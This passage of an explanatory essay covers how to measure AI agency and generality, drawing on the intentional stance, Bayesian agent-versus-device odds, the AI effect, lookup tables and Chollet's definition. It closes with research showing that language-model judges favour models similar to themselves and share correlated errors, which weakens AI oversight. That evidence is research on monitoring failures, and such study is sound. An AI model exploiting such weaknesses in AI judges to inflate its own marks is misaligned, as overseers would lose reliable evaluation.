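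Turing described how people judge, whereas Dennett argues about which judgements are correct. In his view, people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it predicts is an objective fact. By that standard, Martians who denied that people have goals would be wrong, no matter how good their physics was.

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) makes the idea of a pattern more precise. A pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item, whether or not anyone can find that description. For example, 900 black and white dots might form five black bars with a few random errors. Listing the dots takes 900 bits, but describing the bars and listing the errors takes fewer.

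Knowing a system's rules doesn't make such patterns disappear. In the Game of Life, each cell on a grid switches on or off according to one simple rule about its eight neighbours. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of these cells. Anyone who knows the rule could predict the computer's next move by calculating a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand steps, but someone who recognises that it is playing chess could predict the move just by looking for a good one.

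### Turning the choice into a calculation

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, calculate whether a system's behaviour favours the physical or the intentional stance, and how strongly. They leave out the design stance and assume the measurer has already identified the system, its inputs and its outputs.

"Agents and Devices" defines a device as a rule that goes directly from past inputs and outputs to the probability of each possible next output. An agent chooses its outputs to maximise a utility function, which gives each situation a number for how good it is. To predict an agent, the measurer assumes a possible goal, works out the best actions for reaching it, and allows for some mistakes.

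The measurer doesn't know in advance which device or which goal is the right one, so they average over all the candidates. If x stands for the inputs and y for the outputs, the two averages are

M_d = Σ w_d P(y | x, d), over all devices d

M_g = Σ w_u P(y | x, u), over all goals u

Each w is the weight a candidate has before any evidence, and each P is the probability that the candidate would have produced the observed outputs. Agents and devices both start with a probability of one half. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, then gives

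P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Orseau and colleagues call this probability subjective because they think an observer can describe any physical system in either way. A falling stone is better described as a device, since someone who says that it wants to reach the ground must also explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is borderline, because "start heating if it's too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network only maps board positions to moves, but it is better described as an agent, because the goal of winning at the board game Go is simpler to state than the long list of apparently arbitrary numbers that make up its mechanism.

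### Paths through a small grid

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moved around a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They considered four possible goals, one for each balloon, and devices that reacted only to the triangle's last move and the contents of the cell ahead. With four possible moves for each of the 24 combinations of last move and cell contents, there are about 280 trillion possible fixed rules.

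| Path | Favoured description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 250 million to 1 |
| Follows the walls, turning when blocked | Device | Over 30 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The experimenter could make the triangle follow any sequence of moves, so these odds describe only the path, not what was steering it. A measurer who gave each of the four moves a probability of one quarter throughout would have predicted the random path about 20 times better than the device average did. The device description came out ahead only because the agent description predicted that path even worse, and the method has no third option for behaviour without any plan.

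In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon but turned towards the green one before arriving. If the measurer considers only agents that keep the same goal, the published figures favour the device by about a trillion to 1. If the measurer also considers agents that change their minds, the figures favour the agent by about 700 trillion to 1. The path is the same in both cases, so the verdict reverses only because the measurer allows for a change of goal.

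The wall-following path raises a similar doubt. Orseau and colleagues admit that one may be tempted to say the triangle wants to avoid walls, but they think this explanation loses its appeal when compared with a simple rule for turning. But their list of goals contained only the four balloons, so they never calculated how the rule compares with a wish to avoid walls. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) also points out that they tested the method only in small grids.

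### Two measurers and one routine

In the general version of the method, a device whose description takes L bits has weight 2^(−L), and the measurer can weight goals the same way. The lengths depend on a reference machine, as they do in Legg and Hutter's measure. A measurer who already has a short name for the system's routine will therefore give the device description more weight.

Suppose a robot has found the exit of every maze so far. One measurer recognises its routine as "follow the left-hand wall". Another has no concept for this routine and has to spell out how the robot responds to each arrangement of walls. Both could also describe the robot as an agent that wants to find the exit. Each measurer starts by giving the mechanism and agent descriptions equal odds, and both descriptions predict the robot's moves equally well.

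| Measurer | Device description | Agent description | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the routine in their language | 20 bits | 30 bits | 2^10, or 1,024 to 1, for device |
| Has to spell out the routine | 45 bits | 30 bits | 2^15, or 32,768 to 1, for agent |

The first measurer gives the robot about a 0.1% chance of being an agent, and the second gives it about 99.997%. Both calculated correctly from the same observations.

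The example compares one device with one agent, whereas Orseau and colleagues average over all the candidates. In the grid, they gave the four goals equal weights instead of using description lengths. The example also assumes that both measurers need the same number of bits to state the goal. In practice, a measurer who shares the robot's routines may share its goals too. If the first measurer could state the goal in 10 bits, they would favour the agent by 1,024 to 1. Someone who had never heard of Go would have to explain the game before they could describe AlphaGo as trying to win it. A shared representation can therefore favour either description, depending on whether it shortens the routine or the goal more.

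The treatment of computing time can also change the result. Orseau and colleagues consider giving less weight to devices that take a long time to run. But working out an agent's best actions also takes time, and their method doesn't count that time, so everything might start to look like an agent. To correct this, they suggest doubling the number of bits counted for a goal. In the example, this would lengthen the agent description from 30 bits to 60. If nothing else changed, the second measurer would then favour the device by 32,768 to 1.

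In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that anyone judging whether a system is an agent must decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. For example, a thermostat stuck at 20 degrees could have the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees, if that counts as a meaningful goal. A fixed rule that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if the rule itself has to change. The argument is philosophical, and Abel and colleagues leave a formal proof for later work.

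*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the perspective rather than of the system. It proposes sorting systems into three classes by how they process information, and restricts agency to the highest class. That could settle how to label the robot without relying on anyone's vocabulary, if the measurers accept the three classes and agree on the system's boundary.

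### From agency to generality

So far, the two measurers disagree only about whether the robot is an agent. To conclude that the robot is less general, the first measurer needs another premise connecting agency with generality. Abel and colleagues say that the relationship between intelligence and agency is not yet well understood and that it is unclear whether either requires the other.

Whether a system looks like an agent is a separate question from how generally intelligent it is. AlphaGo's policy network looks strongly like an agent, but it only plays Go. Legg and Hutter's measure adds up rewards, so it would give a device full credit for success in a wide range of environments even if the device didn't look like an agent. A graded measure of goal-directedness doesn't measure general intelligence either. In the example from MacDermott and colleagues, the mouse that always goes towards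 the cheese gets the highest possible score for that choice, but it has shown only one skill.

A measurer might assume that success counts only to the extent that the system is an agent. If each measurer multiplied the robot's score by their own probability that it is an agent, the first measurer would reduce the score to about a thousandth of its original value, and the second would hardly change it. The difference would come entirely from the first measurer's short name for wall-following. The "AI effect" and objections to lookup tables also involve the question of whether understanding a method is ever a good reason to give it less credit.

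Another premise is that agents cope better with new situations. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* mentions the related idea that goal-directed models should adapt well to settings unlike those in their training. Suppose both measurers expect an agent to succeed in 80% of new kinds of maze and a device in 10%. The first measurer, who thinks the system is a device, would then predict a success rate of about 10%, and the second would predict about 80%. They could find out who was right by testing the system in 20 new kinds of maze.

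But the first measurer, who knows that the robot follows the left-hand wall, can work out where it will fail without relying on the label. If the robot starts beside an island of walls that isn't connected to the exit, it will circle the island forever. A lower score on such mazes would be accurate. The score would be too low if the measurer also assumed, just because the robot is a device, that it would fail in mazes where wall-following works.

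### Whether more behaviour would settle it

More evidence will lead the measurers to agree if their two descriptions make different predictions. Suppose that, in the new mazes, the agent description gives each observed move a probability of 0.9 and the device description gives it 0.6. Each move multiplies the odds for the agent description by 1.5. The first measurer starts to favour the agent description after 18 moves, and after 35 moves that measurer's odds exceed 1,000 to 1. The second measurer's odds are still about 34 million times higher, because the evidence multiplies both measurers' odds by the same amount, but by then both are nearly certain that the robot is an agent.

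If the agent and device descriptions make the same predictions, a million more moves will leave the first measurer's odds at 1,024 to 1 for the device and the second's at 32,768 to 1 for the agent. This can always happen if the list of devices includes every program, because one of them will contain a planner together with the agent's goal. If the planner takes c bits, describing the agent as a device takes at most c extra bits, so the odds for the agent can never exceed 2^c to 1, however long the measurer watches. For the second measurer, the planner must take at least 15 bits. If it took only 10, the second measurer could describe the device in 40 bits instead of 45, and the odds for the agent would be at most 1,024 to 1. The grid experiments avoided this limit because their devices could react only to the last move and the cell ahead.

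A predictable device can also always be described as an agent. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove that any system whose responses involve no chance is the unique best solution to some problem. They construct an environment in which the system has a three-quarters chance of success at every step as long as it keeps to its usual behaviour. After any departure, success becomes impossible. The system is therefore certain to succeed eventually, whereas a system that behaves differently might depart from the pattern before succeeding and so never succeed. A lectern's goal would amount to behaving like a lectern. No behaviour of such a system can rule out the agent description, though a contrived goal may take many bits to state.

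The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), therefore treats descriptions by mechanism and by goal as two explanations of the same behaviour rather than as competing hypotheses. McGregor also worked on *Agents and Devices*, which uses Bayes' rule to choose between the two descriptions. If both fit everything the robot would ever do, the resulting odds show which is shorter in the measurer's language, not a hidden fact about which kind of thing the robot is.

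Dennett thinks some disagreements could persist even when the predictions differ. In *Real Patterns*, Jones and Brown have different accounts of what Ella believes and wants. They usually predict the same behaviour, but sometimes disagree, for example about whether she will order steak or lobster. Each is sometimes right when they disagree, and neither can find a pattern in the errors that would improve their account. Both do much better than chance in the long run. In Dennett's view there may be no further fact about which account is correct, so the choice depends on what each observer finds practical.

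The maze measurers can at least separate their disagreement about what the robot can do from their disagreement about how to score it. If they expect different results in a new maze, they can test the robot there. If they expect the same results in every maze the robot could face, any remaining difference in their generality scores must come from how much credit they give a success once they have labelled the robot an agent or a device.

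## Crediting a system whose method is understood

After watching a program win a hundred games of chess, some measurers would give it less credit once they had read its code, even though it has still won those games. That is reasonable if the code reveals that the program will fail in situations it hasn't met yet. Otherwise, only the measurer's opinion of the method has changed.

### The AI effect

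The AI effect is the habit of no longer calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it and people understand how. The writer Pamela McCorduck, quoted on the blog Daring Fireball (2016), wrote that "every time somebody figured out how to make a computer do something", critics would say, "That's not thinking." Her examples were playing good checkers and solving simple but relatively informal problems.

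In *Flesh and Machines*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2002) describes one such critic, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who correctly pointed out in the 1960s that chess programs did not play as people do. They tried out moves to a fixed depth and evaluated the resulting positions. In Brooks's account, Dreyfus was "befuddled by the algorithmic nature of this procedure" and decided that it could never produce good play. He said no machine would beat him, but a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT did in 1967. He then said no program would beat a nationally ranked player, and after one did, he said none would beat the world champion. Deep Blue did in 1997. Brooks sees a pattern in which very bright people set limits that computers are not supposed to pass, and repeatedly have to replace those limits with new ones.

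Dreyfus predicted that a known method would fail, so a game of chess could prove him wrong. The critics McCorduck describes accepted that the machine had succeeded but denied that its success showed thinking, so further wins could not refute them.

Both accounts are recollections of public arguments, and neither includes a count of how often people withdrew credit from a machine or let it stand. In 2001 the magazine *American Heritage* reported that most people had come to see Deep Blue's win as simply showing that chess could be reduced to a mass of calculation, but this is a journalist's impression. Brooks and McCorduck also had sympathies of their own. Brooks built robots for a living. McCorduck, in *Machines Who Think*, presents Dreyfus as a committed thinker who finds only what he expects to find, though she says that scientists with the opposite commitment do the same.

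Brooks's own chapter suggests that people had not withdrawn credit from every method that programmers understood. By 2002, he writes, most people were willing to say that a computer with the right software could reason about facts, make decisions and have goals, but not that it could have emotions.

Even where esteem did fall, the cause may have been familiarity rather than understanding. In MIT Technology Review's *Lord of the Robots*, Brooks says that AI has entered everyday life in undramatic ways. Someone who dictates messages every day may stop admiring speech recognition without learning how it works.

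Deep Blue's win may also have taught people something about chess. Before 1997, it was reasonable to suspect that world-class chess required abilities that would be useful elsewhere. Deep Blue could do little besides play chess, so its win was a good reason to treat chess as weaker evidence of general intelligence in machines. Among people, chess skill might still go together with other abilities. A measurer can therefore treat the same win as better evidence of general intelligence in a person than in a machine without being prejudiced.

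### What people think after an explanation

Turing's 1948 remark implies that people who learn a system's method will see less intelligence in it. The studies that come closest to testing this mostly suggest the opposite.

*How Far Do Capability Cues Travel* (2026) compares people who see an AI assistant's explanations with people who don't. It predicts that the explanations will raise the assistant's perceived intelligence, because an assistant that gives reasons for its outputs may look more knowledgeable or thoughtful. It also cites an earlier finding that greater transparency had this effect. But this kind of explanation gives the reason for an output without describing the algorithm that produced it. A shopper who reads "recommended because you bought running shoes" still doesn't know how the program chose the product. Such experiments can show that stated reasons impress people, but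 they don't test the AI effect, which concerns how people judge a system when they see how it works.

People can also be impressed by an explanation they don't understand. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) describes a study of a robot that explained itself in unlabelled numbers. Participants without a background in AI took the numbers as a sign of intelligence because they couldn't make sense of them. Participants with a background in AI couldn't fully understand the numbers either, but associated them with logical, algorithmic thinking. The researchers had expected neither reaction. The first reaction fits the AI effect, but the second fits it badly, because the people most familiar with algorithms thought more highly of the robot when its explanation hinted at one. The study compared kinds of explanation, so it doesn't show what either group would have thought after learning how the robot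 worked.

The most extensive evidence is about knowledge of AI in general. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) compared people's scores on multiple-choice tests about AI, with 17 or 25 questions, with their attitudes. The correlations below follow from the paper's regression results. A negative figure means that people who knew more gave lower ratings.

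| People | What they rated | Correlation with knowledge of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use AI for assignments | −0.23 |
| 401 online participants | Their use of AI tools in the past six months | −0.28 |
| 1,006 people representative of the US population | How magical AI seems | −0.34 |
| The same 1,006 people | Preference for AI over a person on five tasks | −0.32 |
| 1,000 online participants | How magical AI seems | −0.21 |
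| The same 1,000 people | How capable AI is of seven tasks | +0.15 |
| The same 1,000 people | Readiness to adopt AI products | −0.07 |
| 1,099 online participants | Preference for AI over a person on 26 tasks | −0.19 |

The group of 1,000 is the most informative, because the same people rated both magic and capability. Those who answered five more of the 17 questions about AI correctly found it about 0.65 points less magical on a seven-point scale, but 0.35 points more capable. In a follow-up to the study of 26 tasks, people who knew less about AI again did not rate it as more capable than people who knew more.

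The relationship between knowledge of AI and preference for it also depended on the type of task. Tully and colleagues assigned another 1,006 people to either a list of tasks that seem to need distinctly human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial, or a list of related tasks that don't, such as checking facts. With each additional correct answer on the knowledge test, preference for AI was 0.12 points lower for the first list and 0.08 points higher for the second. If people generally looked down on machines they understood, preference would have been lower for both lists.

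These studies are limited as evidence about measurement. Tully and colleagues measured people's knowledge but never changed it, so their studies can't show that learning about AI changes anyone's mind. Their tests cover AI in general, so someone with a high score may know nothing about a particular product's algorithm. Better-informed people may also have rated AI as more capable simply because they knew what it could already do.

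Most of the ratings measure attitudes. The capability rating comes closest to measuring generality, since it covers tasks as different as composing a song, recommending a gift and piloting a plane. But Tully and colleagues averaged the seven answers, and an average doesn't show how evenly people expected AI to succeed across tasks.

Their results also show that intuition is unreliable here. In four surveys, between 64% and 74% of respondents expected people who know more about AI to want to use it more. All 36 insurance executives who answered a similar question said they would aim new AI products at well-informed customers. For the same reason, stories about how knowledge changes people's opinions of machines deserve some caution.

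People who know how a system works may also keep the same impression of it. Brooks describes the students who programmed Kismet, a robot with facial expressions. They knew exactly how it worked, but they were usually unsettled when someone restarted its vision system and it suddenly stopped behaving in a lifelike way, turning its eyes as far as possible in each direction to calibrate them. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) says that even AI experts are prone to attribute humanlike internal representations to AI systems.

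*Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) likewise argues that knowing how a system works is far from certain to remove the impression that it has a mind, and that some people will probably be better than others at switching that impression off. If so, explaining a system to a panel of judges could make them disagree more. These observations concern whether a system seems alive or seems to have a mind, though, and a judge who finds Kismet lifelike may still recognize how few tasks it can do.

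None of these studies explained a system's algorithm to only some participants and then compared how many kinds of new task each group thought the system could handle. The AI effect therefore plausibly explains many arguments about AI, but it has not yet been measured as a bias in scores for generality.

### When the method is a reason for less credit

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a table. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) calculates how big the table would have to be. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 different strings of 100 words. Storing a 100-word reply to each, at about 1,300 bits per reply, would take about 10^403 bits, while the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms.

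Nobody could build the machine, but if it existed, it would reply as sensibly as a person on any topic just by finding the right line in a table. If that isn't intelligence, then good answers are not enough to show that a system is intelligent, and a measurer also has to consider how the system produces them.

Knowing a system's method helps even a judge who cares only about results. Such a judge can argue that the machine is general within its limit, because it copes with every subject that people can discuss in 100 words. But it breaks down as soon as a conversation goes beyond the limit. A judge who knows about the table would expect this, while one who has read only the transcripts would expect the next reply to be as good as the others.

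For example, suppose three systems correctly add any two whole numbers from 0 to 99. The first looks up the answer in a table of 10,000 sums. The second is a circuit that represents each number with seven binary digits, enough for numbers up to 127. The third adds column by column and carries, as children learn to do in school.

| System | 34 + 58 | 110 + 120 | 250 + 317 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | Correct | Fails | Fails |
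| Seven-digit circuit | Correct | Correct | Fails |
| Carrying procedure | Correct | Correct | Correct |

A measurer who has tested only numbers up to 99 gives all three full marks and has no reason to expect them to differ, but one who has seen the designs can fill in the other two columns before running any tests. The lower expectations for the table and the circuit are accurate, and anyone can check them with larger sums.

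Choi builds a definition of intelligence on this contrast. If a system can produce N independent outputs and its full description takes C bits, its intelligence density is

I = log₂ N / C

Block's table has a density of about 10^(−400), because it needs a new entry for every conversation. Choi says a system "knows" a domain only if N can grow without limit while C stays the same. The carrying procedure meets this condition, since the same few rules work for numbers of any length, but the circuit does not, because it needs roughly twice as many gates for numbers with twice as many digits.

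This verdict on the circuit is harsher than its failures require. A measurer who needs sums of at most 20 digits could give full marks to a circuit wide enough to handle them. A real computer running the carrying procedure also must stop when its memory is full. Choi can treat the two so differently only by leaving working memory out of C.

Choi also shows that a measurer can sometimes rule out a table without looking inside the system. A finite rulebook that answers arithmetic questions about any numbers must contain a procedure, because a list of all the answers would never end. Similar reasoning applies to real systems if the measurer knows how much they can store. There are about 8 × 10^19 ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers, and each product takes up to 67 bits. One terabyte holds about 120 billion products, enough for fewer than one in 100 million pairs. If a system of that size correctly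 multiplies 50 pairs chosen at random, with no outside help, it is almost certainly calculating.

Chollet's definition of intelligence provides another reason to discount skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalise from them. Without these allowances, developers could buy almost any level of skill by building in knowledge or adding training data. In a much simplified form, each task contributes

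skill × difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

Suppose two programs reach the same skill in a new game, and the difficulty of generalising is 12 units for both. The first began with 2 units of relevant knowledge and needed 4 units of experience, so its skill is multiplied by 12/(2 + 4), or 2. The second began with 10 units of knowledge and needed 50 of experience, so its skill is multiplied by 12/(10 + 50), or 0.2. The game therefore adds ten times as much to the first program's intelligence score as to the second's.

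This discount does not depend on whether anyone understands the programs. Two measurers who agree on a system's knowledge and experience must give it the same score, even if only one of them can follow the code. However, identifying that knowledge and experience may require someone to look inside the system, and Chollet measures both by program length, so the choice of reference machine matters here as well.

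His formula also measures how well a system learns, not how many kinds of task it can do now. A program with a lot of built-in knowledge may succeed at many kinds of task and still score poorly. Someone using it for a varied job would care about what it can do now, but would care more about how it learns if they expected the job to keep changing.

### Methods unlike the human one

Block and Chollet give reasons to discount particular kinds of method, whereas Millière and Rathkopf warn against discounting a method just because it isn't human. They use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that when a language model matches or beats average human performance by a substantially different strategy, its solution must lack generality. The counterpart for cases where a model fails is auxiliary oversight.

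Millière and Rathkopf also use addition as an example. Suppose a model has learned an algorithm that adds any two numbers, but it isn't the one people use. They say this model is competent at addition, and might even be better at it than people. Like Choi, they deny that a model with a giant table of memorised sums would be competent, since it couldn't handle a new sum. They judge both models by whether the method extends to new problems, not by whether it resembles the human one.

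Millière and Rathkopf expect the objection that human thinking may seem the only suitable standard, since people are the only undisputed example of thinking that uses language, and language models learn from text that people wrote. They accept human thinking as a starting point, so a researcher can look for human abilities in a model first, as long as the human way of doing things doesn't become a requirement. If the definition of an ability includes facts about the brain's physical construction, a computer can't have that ability, and experiments become pointless. They recommend comparing algorithms and setting aside what the systems are made of. As researchers learn more about the models, the list of the models' abilities may come to look quite unlike the human one.

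Millière and Rathkopf argue from an imagined adding model and don't measure how often researchers reason in the way they criticise. A difference from human thinking can also be a useful warning, as when Gemini used colour numbers in its rule for a ConceptARC puzzle. But a measurer could have predicted that the rule would fail from knowing that the numbers were arbitrary, without knowing how people solve the puzzle.

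A measurer can also be wrong about which method a system uses. Millière and Rathkopf note that researchers can find a meaningful-looking circuit in a large neural network even when it contributes little to what the network does. Someone who expects a model to add by carrying digits might find a circuit that resembles carrying and credit the model with a general procedure, when its answers come from a different mechanism. A simple check is to disable the circuit and see whether the model still adds just as well. If it does, its success probably doesn't depend on that circuit, although a backup elsewhere in the network could have taken over.

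The same system can be marked down both because the measurer doesn't share its method (mechanistic chauvinism) and because the measurer understands it (the AI effect). Dreyfus knew how chess programs worked and also knew that they didn't play like people, so his low opinion of them could have come from either fact. To see how the two biases would combine, suppose that the AI effect takes 10 points off a score and mechanistic chauvinism takes off 20.

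| | Measurer understands the method | Measurer does not understand the method |
|---|---|---|
| Method resembles the measurer's own | 10 points lost | 0 points lost |
| Method differs from the measurer's own | 30 points lost | 20 points lost |

With these figures, a program that adds and carries in the familiar way loses 10 points when the measurer has read its code, while a language model whose odd mistakes suggest a foreign and unknown method loses 20. Sharing a method with the measurer is then an advantage overall. If the two penalties were swapped, it would be a disadvantage. Nobody has measured either penalty for generality scores, so the direction of the overall effect is unknown. An experiment that compares only human-like programs, or only programs whose code the judges have read, could not determine it.

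Lowering a system's score because its method is understood would also have odd consequences for people. Brooks regards people as machines whose parts follow describable rules, and argues that being a machine therefore can't rule out having emotions. The same argument applies to intelligence. If neuroscientists one day explained every step by which people solve problems, people could still solve them. If a measurer then lowered everyone's score, the drop would reflect progress in neuroscience even though human ability hadn't changed.

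### Using the method to predict

These cases suggest that knowledge of a system's method should change its score only to the extent that it changes how well we expect the system to do on tasks it hasn't attempted. This applies whether the method is familiar or foreign.

Suppose two measurers, Ann and Ben, agree to count how many of ten kinds of task a system succeeds at, where success means solving at least half the problems. The system has solved 90% of the problems in each of four kinds and hasn't tried the other six. Ann has seen only these results. She expects the system to solve about 70% of the problems in each untested kind, so she predicts a total of ten. Ben has also read the code and found that the system can't keep track of more than 20 objects, which three of the untested kinds require it to do. He expects it to solve 10% in those three and 90% in the other three, so he predicts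 a total of seven. If they then test all six kinds and Ben's predictions about where the system succeeds and fails are correct, both should report seven. Ann has no reason to report a higher figure just because she doesn't know how the code works.

Cara has read the code too. She calls the method mere search and doesn't count the four kinds of problem the system has already solved. If she expects it to fail on new problems of those kinds, she should say so, and the others can test that prediction. If she expects it to keep solving them, she has no grounds for lowering its generality score. She may still think that search shouldn't be called thinking, but that disagreement is only about how to use the word.

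The rule does allow a measurer to reopen an old result. A test uses a few problems to represent a whole kind of problem, and they may represent it badly. If Ben finds the answers to the test problems stored in the system's files, he can predict that it will fail on fresh problems of the same kind. The measurers should then write new problems and use those results.

A prediction about a system deserves more trust when it follows directly from the design. A circuit with seven binary digits cannot store an eighth, so it will fail on larger numbers. Dreyfus's prediction about computer chess depended on a further assumption, that good chess requires insight, which turned out to be false. Measurers should therefore write down their predictions, with probabilities, before each test. Where testing is too expensive, a measurer whose predictions from the code have usually been right can reasonably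 adjust a score, provided that they publish the unadjusted score beside it.

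## Using AI systems as judges of other AI systems

Developers often use one language model to grade another because people are too slow and expensive to read millions of answers. These AI judges also make it easier to study how a measurer's own representations affect a score. A researcher can give the judge and the model it grades the same exam, then compare their answers question by question to calculate how similar the two are. The researcher can then check whether the judge gives higher marks to models that resemble it.

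### A number for similarity

Counting how often two models agree is a poor measure of similarity, because good models agree often just by being right. If two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and are otherwise unrelated, they will both be right about 81% of the time. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement):

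CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would give the same answer. If the models are right with probabilities a₁ and a₂, and every question has n options, then

expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(n − 1)

Here a₁a₂ is the chance that both models are right, and the rest is the chance that both are wrong and happen to choose the same wrong option. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated ones would, and a positive value means they agree more than their accuracies predict.

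Suppose models P, Q and R each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and each question has four options. Expected agreement is 0.36 + 0.16/3, or about 0.41, for every pair.

| Pair | Both right | Both wrong, same answer | Both wrong, different answers | Observed agreement | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 45 | 20 | 5 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| P and R | 45 | 5 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

An older measure, error consistency, records only whether each model is right or wrong. It gives P and Q the same score as P and R, 0.375, although P and Q share four times as many specific mistakes.

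CAPA can also use the probability each model gives to each option. Observed agreement is then how often the models' answers would match if each model drew its answers at random with those probabilities. Two identical models that give 50% to each option on every two-option question have a CAPA of 0, because their draws would match only half the time. So CAPA rises with the models' confidence as well as their similarity. Goel and colleagues found the same main trends with other measures, so confidence probably doesn't fully explain their results.

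### How judges mark models like themselves

Goel and colleagues tested nine judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families on answers from 39 models. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard problems in 14 subjects. The researchers kept 8,707 questions that make sense without answer options and gave each one to every model twice, once as multiple choice and once to answer in its own words. They calculated accuracy and CAPA from the multiple-choice answers. The judges marked the other answers right or wrong without seeing the correct ones.

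All nine judges passed more answers from models that resembled them. The correlation between similarity (CAPA) and the share of answers passed averaged 0.84 and was significant for every judge (p < 0.01). But accurate models also tend to resemble capable judges, and they deserve higher marks. The researchers therefore calculated partial correlations to test whether a judge favours the more similar of two equally accurate models.

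| Judge | Partial correlation | p |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 | 0.00009 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.43 | 0.007 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.42 | 0.009 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 0.00001 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.45 | 0.005 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.35 | 0.034 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.65 | 0.00002 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.65 | 0.00001 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.60 | 0.00007 |

Squaring these figures shows that similarity accounts for 12% to 42% of the variation in marks that accuracy doesn't explain. A separate regression that included both accuracy and similarity gave similar results. The nine results aren't independent, because all the judges marked nearly the same set of models on the same questions.

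The control for accuracy is also imperfect. Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). When five judges with access to the correct answers marked the free-form answers, however, the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models did better than their multiple-choice scores had suggested. Part of the favour that Qwen and Gemma judges showed related models may therefore be deserved.

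Shared mistakes could explain the rest, because a judge without an answer key must rely on its own beliefs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied the simplest case, in which a judge grades other models against its own answers. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the judge's own company, and underrated more accurate ones.

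For example, suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 questions right and marks other agents' answers correct when they match its own. A weaker agent gets 60 right, 56 of which match the judge's answers. It also gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 12 other questions, so the judge scores it 68. A stronger agent gets 90 right, but the judge rejects 14 of those because its own answers to those questions are wrong. The two also share 4 wrong answers, so the judge scores the stronger agent 76 + 4, or 80. The judge has raised the weaker agent's score by 8 points and lowered the stronger agent's by 10, without any preference about who wrote the answers.

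Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation. To show that a model's similarity to the judge raises its score, they would need to reduce that similarity without making the model less capable, and nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

### Mistakes become more alike as models improve

If similarity raises marks, it matters whether models are becoming more similar. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity, measured by CAPA, was higher among the more accurate models on both MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, another collection of hard tasks. The trend held within individual subjects and was stronger for models trained to follow instructions. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend.

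Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in other collections of models. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, but accurate models shared more errors even after the researchers controlled for company. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

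More recent models show the pattern too. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Among five weaker open-weight models, the correlation was only 0.20. The researchers did not identify the cause.

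Mistakes in the labels could produce part of this correlation. If a label is wrong, every judge that chooses the better answer appears to make the same error. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong, and each judge independently makes a real error on 4% of the pairs. Each judge would then appear to be about 92% accurate, and the correlation between their apparent errors would be about 0.46, although their real errors are uncorrelated. When Hossain and colleagues randomly changed up to 10% of the labels for a group of ten weaker judges, the correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But those judges were right only about 63% of the time, so wrong labels could account for only a small part of their apparent errors. Wrong labels could account for a much larger part of the apparent errors of judges that are right more than 90% of the time.

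Whatever the cause, a panel of similar judges is less informative than its size suggests. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their average verdict is about as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

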